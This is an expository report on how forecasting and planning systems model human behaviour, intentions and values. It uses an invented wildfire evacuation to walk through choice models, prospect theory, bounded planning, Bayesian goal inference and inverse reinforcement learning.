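# Modelling human values and individual intentions in planning and forecasting systems

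## What it means to model a person

A *human model* is any part of a system that predicts what people do, approve of or want. For example, software in a self-driving car estimates whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, and an online shop ranks its goods by what a customer will probably buy. Two kinds of system use human models. A *forecasting system* gives probabilities for future events, here for what people will do, and takes no action itself. A *planning system* is an AI system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences, including how people will respond.

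There is no standard, ready-made model of a human. Ho and Griffiths (2021) report in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers regularly ask them for the most up-to-date model of human behaviour in a form that fits into a control system, and that they cannot provide one.

An invented example illustrates the difficulties. A wildfire has reached the first houses of a town of 4,000 people. The only road out has two lanes and crosses a bridge that the fire will make impassable in about 40 minutes. The town's emergency planning system sends evacuation messages to phones, sets the traffic signals and dispatches buses. Within it, a forecasting system estimates what residents will do. Ana, a resident, is already safe 12 kilometres down the road. Her father is one of 40 patients in the town's clinic. At a junction, she turns her car round and drives back towards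 the town.

### What Ana does, and what lies behind it

Her *behaviour* is what a roadside camera could record: the car slows, turns and heads back. Even this takes some interpretation. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers writing about learning preferences from recorded behaviour, imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. A program that labels actions in video has to decide whether the blow is evidence of his values before anything can be inferred about him.

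An *intention* is a plan that a person has committed to. Ana intends to drive to the clinic, put her father in the car and get out before the bridge closes. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that intentions are a distinct state of mind that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs, because people settle plans in advance and then arrange the rest of their conduct around them. Plans can only guide conduct this way if their parts fit together. Someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is not time for both, but it would be irrational to *intend* both. Ana may want to be with her children at the shelter and with her father at the clinic, but once she intends to fetch her father, a forecaster can expect her to arrange her other plans around that, for instance by calling someone to look after the children.

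Not every purposeful act has a matching intention. Bratman describes a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, who knows that both machines will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He tries for both and hits one. He hit it intentionally, but he can't have intended to hit that one in particular, because he was trying just as hard for the other and knew he couldn't hit both. Ana might likewise ring two neighbours, hoping that one of them will drive her father. If a system treated each call as evidence that she intended that particular neighbour to drive him, it would wrongly conclude that she planned for both to do so.

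Computer scientists adopted the idea of commitment. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) traces much of their work on it to Cohen and Levesque's 1990 article "Intention = Choice + Commitment", and adds that people commit to a time as well as a goal. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) summarises Cohen and Levesque's "persistent goal" as one that an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is out of reach. If Ana has such a goal, she should end her drive when she gets a message that her father is already on a bus, but a message that the road is dangerous should stop her only if it convinces her that she can't get through.

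Not everyone accepts intention as a separate category. *For a science of layered mechanisms* treats an intention as a goal at a late stage, one that the person has judged possible, has seen won't come about without her, and is now acting on or ready to act on. The dispute matters little for building a human model, because on either account the system has to work out whether Ana is acting on the goal herself or is ready to.

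Her *goal* is the state of affairs she is trying to bring about, in which her father is out of danger. She could pursue the same goal by a different plan, such as staying at the junction and phoning the clinic. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, name two marks of a goal. It steers behaviour rationally, which a desire or a habit may not do, and it combines with other goals and with new knowledge. Psychologists use the second mark to test for a goal. They move the water in a maze, and if a rat soon stops running to the old spot, they take that as evidence that it had a goal and wasn't merely following a habit. Suppose Ana turns at this junction every weekday on her way home. When she hears that her father has left the clinic, she will turn back if she turned for his sake, but carry on if she turned from habit.

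A *preference* is a ranking of options. Ana would rather have a bus fetch her father than fetch him herself, but she would rather fetch him herself than leave him there. The camera can't show the first preference because nobody has offered her the bus, but it is the one the planning system most needs.

A *value* is broader and lasts longer. Ana thinks that children owe their parents care, and she'll still think so after the fire is out. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes values as drivers of both individual and shared decisions. It reviews 172 papers on "value alignment", roughly the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, and finds that the definitions were diverse and often shallow where the papers gave any. Some of those papers use the term for matching a system's objective to a person's, while others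 use it for choosing social norms that serve a value. A claim to have "aligned" a system is therefore hard to interpret until someone specifies which of these the system is supposed to track.

### States, policies and rewards

A *state*, written s, describes the situation at one moment, such as where Ana is, whether the bridge is open, and whether her father is still in the clinic. An *action*, a, is something she can do in that state, such as driving on or turning back. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, turning back might have a 0.6 probability of getting her to the clinic before the bridge closes.

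A *policy*, π, is a complete rule for what an agent does in each state. If Ana always takes the same action a in a given state s, then π(s) = a. If her behaviour varies, π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s. When the forecasting system assigns a probability of 0.7 to Ana turning back at the junction, it is estimating one probability in her policy.

A *reward function*, R(s, a), scores situations and actions by how much an agent wants them. A *decision procedure*, p, is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, biases and errors included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, who call p the "planner" and let rewards run from −1 to 1, join the pieces in one line:

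π = p(R)

A person's policy is the result of applying their decision procedure to their reward function. Suppose that at the junction Ana's reward function gives 0.8 to turning back and 0.2 to driving on, and ignore later steps. If her decision procedure is to take the action with the highest score, she turns back. If it is to do what the car in front does, and that car drives on, she drives on too, although what she wants hasn't changed. The most common assumption about the decision procedure is noisy-rational choice, in which people choose better options more often, but not always.

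Armstrong and Mindermann put false beliefs inside p, along with every other source of error. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model them separately. In their model, a person has her own version of T, which may be wrong, and acts sensibly given that version. The choice between the two approaches matters when the system is meant to correct an error, because giving the person information is the right response to a wrong belief about the bridge but not to a lapse of attention.

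The reward numbers mean less than they seem to. Researchers usually assume that an agent cares about the expected sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with γ between 0 and 1.

Abel and Ho argue that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank the options the same way, so the numbers are only a notation for preferences.

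The notation also has gaps. Abel and Ho report a theorem that no reward function that depends only on the current state can express certain ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, suppose two signals on the road out of a town can each favour northbound or southbound traffic. The town will accept both north or both south, but a mixture sends cars into each other. If the first signal is set to north, the second must earn more for north than for south. If the first is set to south, the reverse must hold. No single pair of rewards for the second signal can meet both conditions. Adding the first signal's setting to the state solves the problem, but somebody has to notice that it is missing.

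### Predicting, helping, and acting for a town

Predicting what Ana will do requires only a good estimate of her policy, π. A forecaster can use what Ho and Griffiths call a *forward model*, which predicts a person's likely actions from her beliefs and goals, or skip beliefs and goals and fit π to records of past behaviour. Helping Ana get what she wants requires an *inverse model*, which infers her goals and beliefs from her actions. Acting on what the townspeople value together requires more than an inverse model.

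Predicting what a person will do is different from helping her do what she intends. Suppose a driver brakes hard on an icy road, expecting the car to stop as it would on a dry one, and skids. A system that imitated her perfectly would predict her actions correctly, but it would skid too if it drove the car. To help her, a system has to estimate what she expected the brake to do, and then do whatever will bring that about. Reddy and colleagues built a system of this kind. They first estimated people's beliefs about how their controls worked, from tasks where the goal was known, and then used those beliefs to infer what the same people were trying to do in a new task. When twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the estimated beliefs explained their play better than the game's real physics did. The study was small, used a simple game, and assumed that players act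 nearly optimally given their beliefs, but it at least shows that a system can estimate and use the gap between what a person does and what she is trying to do.

Wrong beliefs are only one source of that gap. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) discusses programs that learn to read X-rays from radiologists' past diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and a program that predicts their diagnoses reproduces those errors. Temptation is another source. Kleinberg et al. imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and keeps buying larger bags of the crisps she is trying to ration. They also cite an audit of Facebook in which the feed ranked posts by friends of another ethnic group lower, though users said they valued those posts equally. The bias did not appear in the site's friend suggestions, where people choose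 more deliberately, which supports the paper's explanation that the feed had learned from clicks made without much thought.

More accurate predictions won't necessarily reveal that a model is wrong about what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that a system has the whole human policy, a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks it is still an open problem to extract from that table even a reasonable approximation of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function. Christiano considers the model of a person's mistakes "the main affair" because it determines which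 parts of her behaviour the system should leave out.

A system that can't ask Ana might instead ask a language model what someone like her would be aiming at. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It compared 175 people with five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a game where the player picks which of six potions to brew and then has to discover its recipe. People explored gradually and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either kept using one recipe they had found or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model looked much alike. Telling two of the models that they were university students in an experiment helped only a little. The result shows that a model can talk fluently about human goals without choosing them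 as people do. It doesn't measure how today's systems would do in an emergency, because a potion game is very different from a fire and newer models have come out since.

Suppose the planning system has all of this right for every resident, and helps each one separately. Sixty people have relatives in the clinic and want to drive in. One car on the inbound lane does no harm, so the system gives Ana green signals, then does the same for the other 59. Their cars fill the lane that the clinic's buses need. A bus trip that should take 15 minutes takes 50, and the bridge closes after 40, so most of the 60 end up worse off even though the system helped each of them towards their goal.

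Better coordination could fix the traffic, but it could not resolve a disagreement about how the road should be used. Some residents think the clinic's patients should go first, some would put families with small children first, and some hold that no one may stop a daughter from fetching her father. Knowing each person's reward function doesn't settle how much each person should count. To settle that, the town needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's rankings or ratings into one ranking or decision, and choosing the rule is itself a moral and political decision.

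### Two meanings of "threat"

A model of people has to distinguish hazards from coercive threats. A *hazard* is a source of harm with no demand attached, such as a fire, a flood or a failing bridge. A *coercive threat* is a statement by someone that they will do harm unless a demand is met, as when a caller says he will cut the clinic's power unless the town pays him. Nothing Ana promises will stop the fire from reaching the clinic, whereas the caller wants the town to believe that paying him will make a difference. His policy may depend on how he expects the town to respond, so the planning system has to model him as well as the people he frightens. Wording alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. A firefighter who tells Ana "leave now or you'll burn" is warning her of a hazard, because he wouldn't be the one causing the harm.

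This report first covers choosing a model of how people decide, inferring a person's goal, predicting a known individual, testing that prediction, and planning around people who react, including attackers and people facing danger or coercion. It then covers the limits on what behaviour can reveal, how to represent values and combine those of many people, the failures that follow when a system optimises its model of people, and what the evidence supports.

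## Choosing a model of how people decide

To forecast what Ana will do, a system needs both an estimate of what she wants and a decision procedure that turns her wants into probabilities. Half an hour earlier, she is still at home when the first evacuation message reaches her phone. She can leave town, drive to the clinic to fetch her father first, or stay at home. The system has estimated her *utility* for each option, a number for how much she wants it, as 2 for leaving, 1 for fetching her father and 0 for staying. If she always took the option with the highest utility, she would certainly leave. People are less consistent than that, and the main models differ in how they explain the inconsistency.

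### Noisy-rational choice

The usual starting point is noisy-rational choice:

P(a) = exp(b·U(a)) / Σ exp(b·U(a′))

U(a) is the utility of option a, the sum runs over all of Ana's options, and b measures how reliably she picks the best one. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and as b grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

| Option | Utility | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
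| Leave | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Fetch father | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The value of b matters a good deal to the town. If all 60 people with relatives in the clinic had Ana's utilities, the system should predict that about 15 of them would drive there at b = 1, but about three at b = 3. Choices alone can't determine b and the scale of the utilities separately, because doubling every utility and halving b gives the same probabilities.

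*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula above to the psychologist Duncan Luce. In his rule, the chance of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. The formula follows if desirability grows exponentially with utility. Roboticists use the formula to predict the actions of pedestrians, drivers and people who share a workspace with a robot arm, and security researchers use it to predict those of attackers. It needs only one number besides the utilities, and it gives every option some chance, so a single surprising act doesn't contradict the model.

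Its best-known fault is that rewriting the list of options can change the predicted probabilities even when nothing about Ana has changed. If "leave" is split into "leave by car" and "leave by bus", each with utility 2, then at b = 1 the total probability of leaving rises from 0.67 to 0.80, and the probability of fetching her father falls from 0.24 to 0.15. If a programmer listed each of the next 30 minutes as a separate time to leave, but listed the trip to the clinic only once, that trip would get a probability of about 0.01, and the system would reserve no road space for it.

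Adding an option should sometimes change the forecast. For example, a bus makes it possible for a neighbour without a car to leave. But the formula gives an added option the same boost whether it is a new possibility or an existing one with a new label.

Bobu and colleagues tested the fault on people. They showed participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short routes round it, and 47.5% chose the left one. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, both similar to the first. Noisy-rational choice predicted that only 23% of them would now go left, but 41% did. The proposed repair divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, itself included:

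P(a) ∝ exp(U(a)) / Σ similarity(a, a′)

This predicted 47.5%. The trial had only 37 people, so it is evidence against the 23% but too small to distinguish 41% from 47.5%. With the repair, Ana's probability of leaving goes back to 0.67 if the system treats her car and bus as identical, and is 0.73 if it treats them as half alike. Someone still has to decide which features make two options similar.

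### Prospect theory

Noisy-rational choice treats every departure from the best option as random, but many departures run in the same direction for most people. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *prospect theory*, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes these regularities. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. People also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The standard formulas are:

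v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

V = Σ w(p)·v(x)

The *value function* v turns a gain or loss x into a subjective value, and λ sets how much worse a loss feels than an equal gain. The *weighting function* w turns a probability p into the weight it carries in the decision. The 1992 version applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given gain, or at least as badly as a given loss. This makes no difference when only one outcome differs from the reference point.

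*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) uses α = 0.88 and γ = 0.52 to plot the theory's predictions. With those values, a 5% chance is weighted as about 15%, and a 95% chance as about 70%. If Ana plans to reach the shelter at a set time, driving might be certain to make her 10 minutes late, while the bus has an even chance of being on time or 20 minutes late. The expected delay is the same, but with λ = 2.25 the car scores −17.1 and the bus −11.6, so the theory predicts that she will take the bus. If driving would instead make her one minute late for certain, and the bus had a 5% chance of being 20 minutes late, the expected delays would again be equal. The car would then score −2.3 and the bus −4.8, so the theory predicts that she would drive, whereas a model with a single attitude to risk could not predict both choices.

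These scores don't include any noise. A forecaster usually puts V in place of U in the noisy-rational formula, which changes how options are valued but keeps choices noisy. The comparisons below show that leaving the noise out makes predictions worse.

The reference point is harder to supply. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, describe how traffic researchers changed the reference point from the time a trip takes on an empty road to the time travellers had budgeted for it. A 10-minute delay is a loss if Ana expected to arrive on time, but a large gain if she expected to sit in traffic for an hour, in which case the theory predicts caution instead of gambling. Han and colleagues also call estimating each person's parameters a major bottleneck, because it usually takes surveys or controlled experiments.

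More basically, people may not perform anything like this calculation. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, asked 2,640 people to choose which of two customers to target with a promotion. The promotion raised the chosen customer's chance of buying, and participants earned money for each sale. Half the participants also saw the resulting odds of zero, one or two sales. Prospect theory, applied to those odds, predicted choices well, but Hong and colleagues consider it an implausible account of the people who never saw the odds and would have had to work them out. A computer search for simpler formulas found that these people's choices depended mainly on how much the promotion raised a customer's chance of buying and how high the chance then was. Adding a prospect-theory term explained how seeing the odds changed people's choices.

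Showing the odds therefore changed how people chose. When the two promotions raised the chances equally, both groups preferred the customer who was already more likely to buy, but in the low-payoff version this preference was about half as strong among people who saw the odds as among people who did not. If the planning system starts showing residents the probability that the bridge will close, it may need a different model for those who read the message.

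### Limited planning

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out another gap in noisy-rational choice. In the formula, an option's probability depends on how good the option really is, but not on how hard that is to find out. A chess player is much more likely to see a win in one move than a win in eight, although both are wins.

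Their model gives each person a budget k, such as the number of steps she looks ahead, and averages over the budgets she might have:

P(a | s) = Σ P(k)·P(a | s, k)

Ana looks only a few steps ahead, so she considers the clear road into town and the clinic six minutes away, but not the time it takes to get her father into the car, the queue on the way out, or the bridge. The model uses her past behaviour to estimate both her reward function and her planning budget, which is the number of steps she looks ahead. For many kinds of search this takes little computation, because a search that looks 20 steps ahead also produces the answers for one to 19 steps.

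Jacob and colleagues tried the model on three tasks:

| Task | Whose choices | Latent budget model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in a maze | Simulated agents | 44% | 20%, noisy-rational |
| Which colour a speaker means, with players grouped by skill | People | 84.0% | 83.9%, noisy-rational |
| The same, with games grouped by difficulty | People | 82.7% | 83.5%, noisy-rational |
| Next chess move, with players grouped by rating | People | 44.17% | 43.77%, another search model |

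The most impressive-looking result, from the maze task, is weak evidence about people because Jacob and colleagues generated the behaviour with the same kind of limited search that their model assumes. It shows that the method can recover a planning limit where one exists. On human choices, the gains in accuracy were tiny, and on one version of the language task the model did slightly worse than noisy-rational choice.

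The estimated budgets are more informative than the accuracy scores. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. In the language task, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The weakest pairs fitted a model in which speakers use words literally, while stronger pairs fitted a mixture in which some speakers also consider how the listener will interpret them. Estimating how far ahead someone plans could help a system decide what to point out to them, even if it barely improves the forecast.

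### False beliefs

Ana may plan carefully and still choose badly because she is wrong about the world. Suppose her utility of 1 for fetching her father comes from a two-in-three chance that both get out, worth 3, and a one-in-three chance that the fire traps them, worth −3. If she wrongly believes the bridge will stay open longer, and puts the chance of getting out at nine in ten, she acts on a utility of 2.4. At b = 1, her probability of driving to the clinic rises from 0.24 to 0.57.

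Reddy and colleagues' model keeps noisy-rational choice but calculates the utilities from the person's own beliefs. It selects the beliefs that best explain her actions on tasks with known goals. One task isn't enough, because a model could explain any action by supposing that the person expects it to lead straight to the goal. The 12 people who played Lunar Lander therefore had nine different landing sites to aim for.

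The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and the beliefs that best fit their play were of a slower game than the real one. When the assistance system used those beliefs to correct their key presses, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that modelling beliefs can help people, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to think through. Their method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, whereas Ana's may change with every message she receives. In the human study, the method searched only 100 random settings of the game's physics. A resident's beliefs about fire, traffic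 and the clinic's evacuation plan could be wrong in many more ways.

### How the models compare

Most large comparisons use gambles for money, and there the strongest rival to prospect theory is a model called BEAST, short for "Best Estimate and Sampling Tools". Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, explain how it works. A person prefers option A to option B if

(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

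EV is an option's average payoff and e is random noise. ST is the average of a few outcomes the person imagines. She may imagine them according to their real odds, treat every outcome as equally likely, think only of the worst one, or consider only whether each outcome is a gain or a loss. She imagines both options under similar luck, which makes her sensitive to regret. BEAST has no value function or weighting function.

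Large studies have disagreed about which model is better. A 2022 comparison by He, Analytis and Bhatia ranked a version of prospect theory first among 58 models, but it left out models that need simulation, including BEAST. Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison with BEAST included. Prospect theory did best on gambles researchers had designed by hand. BEAST matched or beat it when the gambles were random and the model had to predict the choices of people it had no data on. A town's forecasting system is usually in the second situation, because it has to predict how unfamiliar people will make unfamiliar choices.

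In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) scored each model by how many people a forecaster would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. On 48 new gambles, BEAST scored about 15, prospect theory with noise about 7, and prospect theory without noise just under 1, though BEAST had the advantage of some extra training data.

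The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), is the most recent broad comparison. It tested BEAST-GB, a machine-learning model that takes BEAST's predictions and the ideas behind BEAST as inputs. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted risky choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks with extensive training data. It also carried over well to new experimental settings. Plonsky helped to develop BEAST and co-wrote all three of these papers, so an independent comparison would be worth having. The 2018 competition behind the 2019 paper offers some reassurance, because its organisers published the test gambles only after the deadline for entries.

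These contests don't rank models of latent planning budgets or false beliefs, because a single gamble with stated odds requires no planning ahead and leaves people little to be wrong about. In an evacuation, people have to plan ahead a lot and can be wrong about many things.

### Which model to use

With little data, a theory is more useful than a flexible learning program. The 2018 competition gave entrants 210 choice problems to learn from, and the only entry without any behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) combines the two by training a neural network on choices that a theory predicts, then adjusting it with a smaller set of real choices. A town with records of one evacuation drill should probably start with noisy-rational choice, group similar options together, and estimate b for broad groups of residents. It won't have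 enough data to estimate a separate value function or planning depth for each person.

A large dataset helps less if it describes a different kind of choice. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports that mixtures of theory and machine learning predict choices best when gambles are described in numbers, but that models without behavioural theory do better when the gambles are described in words. Residents in a fire get their information from text messages, neighbours and smoke, so a model's success with numerical gambles is weak evidence that it will predict what they do. If no dataset covers a similar choice, the system can test its plan under several models. If all 60 relatives were like Ana, the models in the examples above would predict from three to 34 of them on the road to the clinic. A plan that keeps the buses moving in both cases doesn't depend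 on picking the right model.

The choice of model also depends on whether the system has to explain behaviour or only predict it. To decide how many buses to send, the system needs a good count, and it can use BEAST-GB or a language model trained on choice data if either proves accurate. To decide what to tell Ana, it needs her reason for driving to the clinic. If she is wrong about the bridge, it should tell her when the bridge closes. If she hasn't thought about the return trip, it should explain what that involves. If she understands both and is going anyway, she needs a seat on a bus for her father.

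A good fit doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and choosing the wrong one can distort what the system infers about her wants. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) treats its prospect-theory estimates as a summary of behaviour, not the mechanism behind it, which is a sensible default for the other models too. Changing one possible cause at a time gives better evidence. If drivers who have read the bridge's closing time head for the clinic as often as similar drivers who haven't, a mistake about the closing time probably isn't why they go there.

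## Inferring a person's goal from what they do

The forecasts so far started from what Ana wants and predicted what she would do. Usually the system has to infer what she wants from what she does, because it can observe where her car goes but not her goal. *Goal inference* is working out what someone is trying to do from their actions so far. Most methods do this by applying Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to a model of choice such as noisy-rational choice.

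### Updating at each turn

Ana has now left home by car. The system first lists her possible goals, leaving town and fetching her father. It then gives each goal a *prior*, its probability before anyone has seen her drive. With staying at home ruled out, the priors from the earlier forecast at b = 1 are about 0.7 for leaving town and 0.3 for fetching her father.

At the first crossing she turns towards the clinic. The turn adds four minutes to her trip if she is leaving town, and saves four if she is fetching her father. The system needs the probability of the turn under each goal. If b = 0.5 per minute and her only alternative is to drive straight on, noisy-rational choice gives the turn a probability of 0.12 under "leave" and 0.88 under "fetch father". Bayes' rule combines these with the priors:

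P(g | a) = P(a | g)·P(g) / Σ P(a | g′)·P(g′)

Here g is a goal, a is the action, and the sum is over all the goals on the list. The probability of "fetch father" is now (0.88 × 0.3) / (0.88 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.7), or 0.76. This new probability, the *posterior*, becomes the prior when she reaches the next crossing. To predict her action there, the system averages the action probabilities under the two goals, weighted by each goal's current probability.

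| Turns towards the clinic so far | Probability of "fetch father" | Probability that she takes the next such turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The second turn is evidence of her goal only if she could have done something else. If the first turn put her on a one-way street that leads into the second, she would make the second turn whatever her goal was, and the posterior should stay at 0.76. The posterior also depends on b. After a single turn, it is 0.54 if b is 0.25 and 0.96 if b is 1, so a system that overestimates how carefully people choose their routes will be too sure of where they are going.

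Even when its assumptions are right, the method often ranks the wrong goal first early in a trip. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who each walked to one of 24 places by a nearly shortest path. The researchers gave a Bayesian method a good model of how the pedestrians moved and a record of where each one had gone before. It ranked the true destination first in 34.8% of cases after half the walk and in 67.7% after nine-tenths of it, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Real people will probably be harder to predict, because they don't follow programmed rules.

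### Plans that fail

Working out how much a turn lengthens a route is easy on a small road map, but in larger problems an observer would have to find the best course of action for every possible goal from every possible state before the person acts. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids most of this work by assuming that people plan as they go. In the model, people search ahead for a limited time, carry out the partial plan they have found, and search again when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

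The *sequential inverse plan search* algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. Each new observation increases the weight of the hypotheses that fit it and reduces the weight of the rest. The algorithm extends a hypothesised plan only when the person has reached the end of it or departed from it, so it never has to compute a complete plan for every goal. It can also discard improbable hypotheses and propose new ones, so a goal it has dropped can return. In a maze game with locked doors, keys and three gems, the algorithm needed 3.3 seconds of preparation. A method that computed a noisy-rational policy for each gem in advance needed 3,326 seconds and did no better than chance.

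This model can also recognise a goal from a plan that fails. In one maze, the player uses up a key on a door near the blue gem without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. The player can no longer reach the gem, but the algorithm still infers that the blue gem was its goal. Earlier methods of plan recognition assumed that people could always achieve their goals, so they could not explain a player who gets stuck. Ana could make a similar mistake by driving straight to the clinic with too little charge in her car to get back out. A system that assumed complete, workable plans would treat this as evidence against the goal "fetch father", because someone with that goal would have borrowed another car. A system that allows for limited planning can infer that she planned only as far as the clinic, and warn her.

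Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two small tests with people. In the first, eight observers watched ten runs through the maze, six of which included detours or failures, and judged every few steps which gem the player wanted. The algorithm's probabilities correlated with the observers' average judgements at 0.89. The noisy-rational comparison reached only 0.51, although it had access to the players' full paths in advance. In the second test, five people each produced 30 runs themselves. Three-quarters of the way through a run, the algorithm's top guess was right 79% of the time in the maze, and 73% of the time in a game where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The second test is more relevant to forecasting because it compares the algorithm's guesses with people's actual goals rather than with observers' judgements.

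Onlookers are also biased. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) showed 47 people part of an agent's path as it collected components, and asked what it was building. Bayesian inference over all possible plans correlated at 0.765 with their answers, while a model favouring plans that are easy to foresee reached 0.916. Nakahashi and Yamada chose tasks on which the two models would disagree, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday cases. But a system tuned to match traffic wardens' guesses about drivers could also learn the wardens' bias.

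Much simpler methods may be enough near the end of an action. In *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains*, Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021) filmed two actors reaching for one of 18 objects on a table, then stopped the film and asked viewers to guess the object. A model that simulated the body's most efficient reach predicted the guesses slightly better than simpler rules did early in the movement, and it also helped when an obstacle was in the way. As the movement went on, simply extending the path of the hand worked increasingly well. Similarly, a system hardly needs to model Ana's planning once she is indicating at the clinic gate, but it may need to when she is still two kilometres away and half the streets are closed.

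### Learning the costs from many trips

In the example, the only cost of a route was time. Drivers also care about things like road width and smoke, and someone has to decide how much each counts. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function from recorded behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version that suits noisy records of driving. It describes each route ξ by a list of features f(ξ), such as minutes of driving, and gives each feature a weight w:

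P(ξ | w) = exp(w·f(ξ)) / Σ exp(w·f(ξ′))

This is noisy-rational choice applied to whole routes. The objective is to find the weights that make the recorded routes as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log P(ξᵢ | w)

Suppose the records of an earlier fire show drivers choosing between two roads. The hill road takes ten minutes. The river road takes six, two of them beside the fire. In the records, 88% of drivers took the hill road, so the average driver spent 0.24 minutes beside the fire. As before, an ordinary minute costs 0.5. The algorithm has to find the extra penalty for a minute beside the fire:

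| Extra penalty per minute beside the fire | Predicted share on the river road | Predicted average minutes beside the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |

With no penalty, the model predicts far more time beside the fire than drivers spent there, so the algorithm raises the penalty until the prediction matches the records, which happens at 2. With more features, it adjusts all the weights until every average matches. Many probability distributions over routes could reproduce the same averages. The method picks the one with maximum *entropy*, which spreads probability over routes as evenly as the averages allow and so adds as few assumptions as possible beyond them.

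The model was first applied to taxi driving. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) trained it on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers, then used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a driver partway through a route. Predicting the destination is goal inference, with learned costs instead of assumed ones. The model's weights apply to features rather than to particular streets, so it can also make predictions for streets that a driver has never used.

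The weights still depend on where the records came from. Records of taxi drivers on an ordinary day show little about how a town's residents weigh smoke against time. Features that occur together are also hard to separate. If the police had closed one lane of the river road, drivers might have avoided it because of the queue, and the algorithm would have wrongly attributed this to the fire. A later section discusses whether such weights describe what drivers really want.

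### Beliefs, goals and language models

Ana might instead be leaving town and wrongly believe that the main road is blocked, in which case she would expect the turn towards the clinic to save her four minutes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she believes this if she is leaving town. Two turns then raise the probability of "fetch father" to only 0.67, instead of 0.96. More turns of the same kind can never raise it above 0.68, because she would be just as likely to make them if she held the mistaken belief. The system needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether she has opened the message that says the main road is clear.

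The system therefore has to infer goals and beliefs together. Because a programmer can't write down every belief that might matter, several methods since 2025 have used language models instead. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) scores each combination of goal and belief by how probable it makes the person's actions, and takes those probabilities from a language model. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot that builds something with a person. A language model predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the person did.

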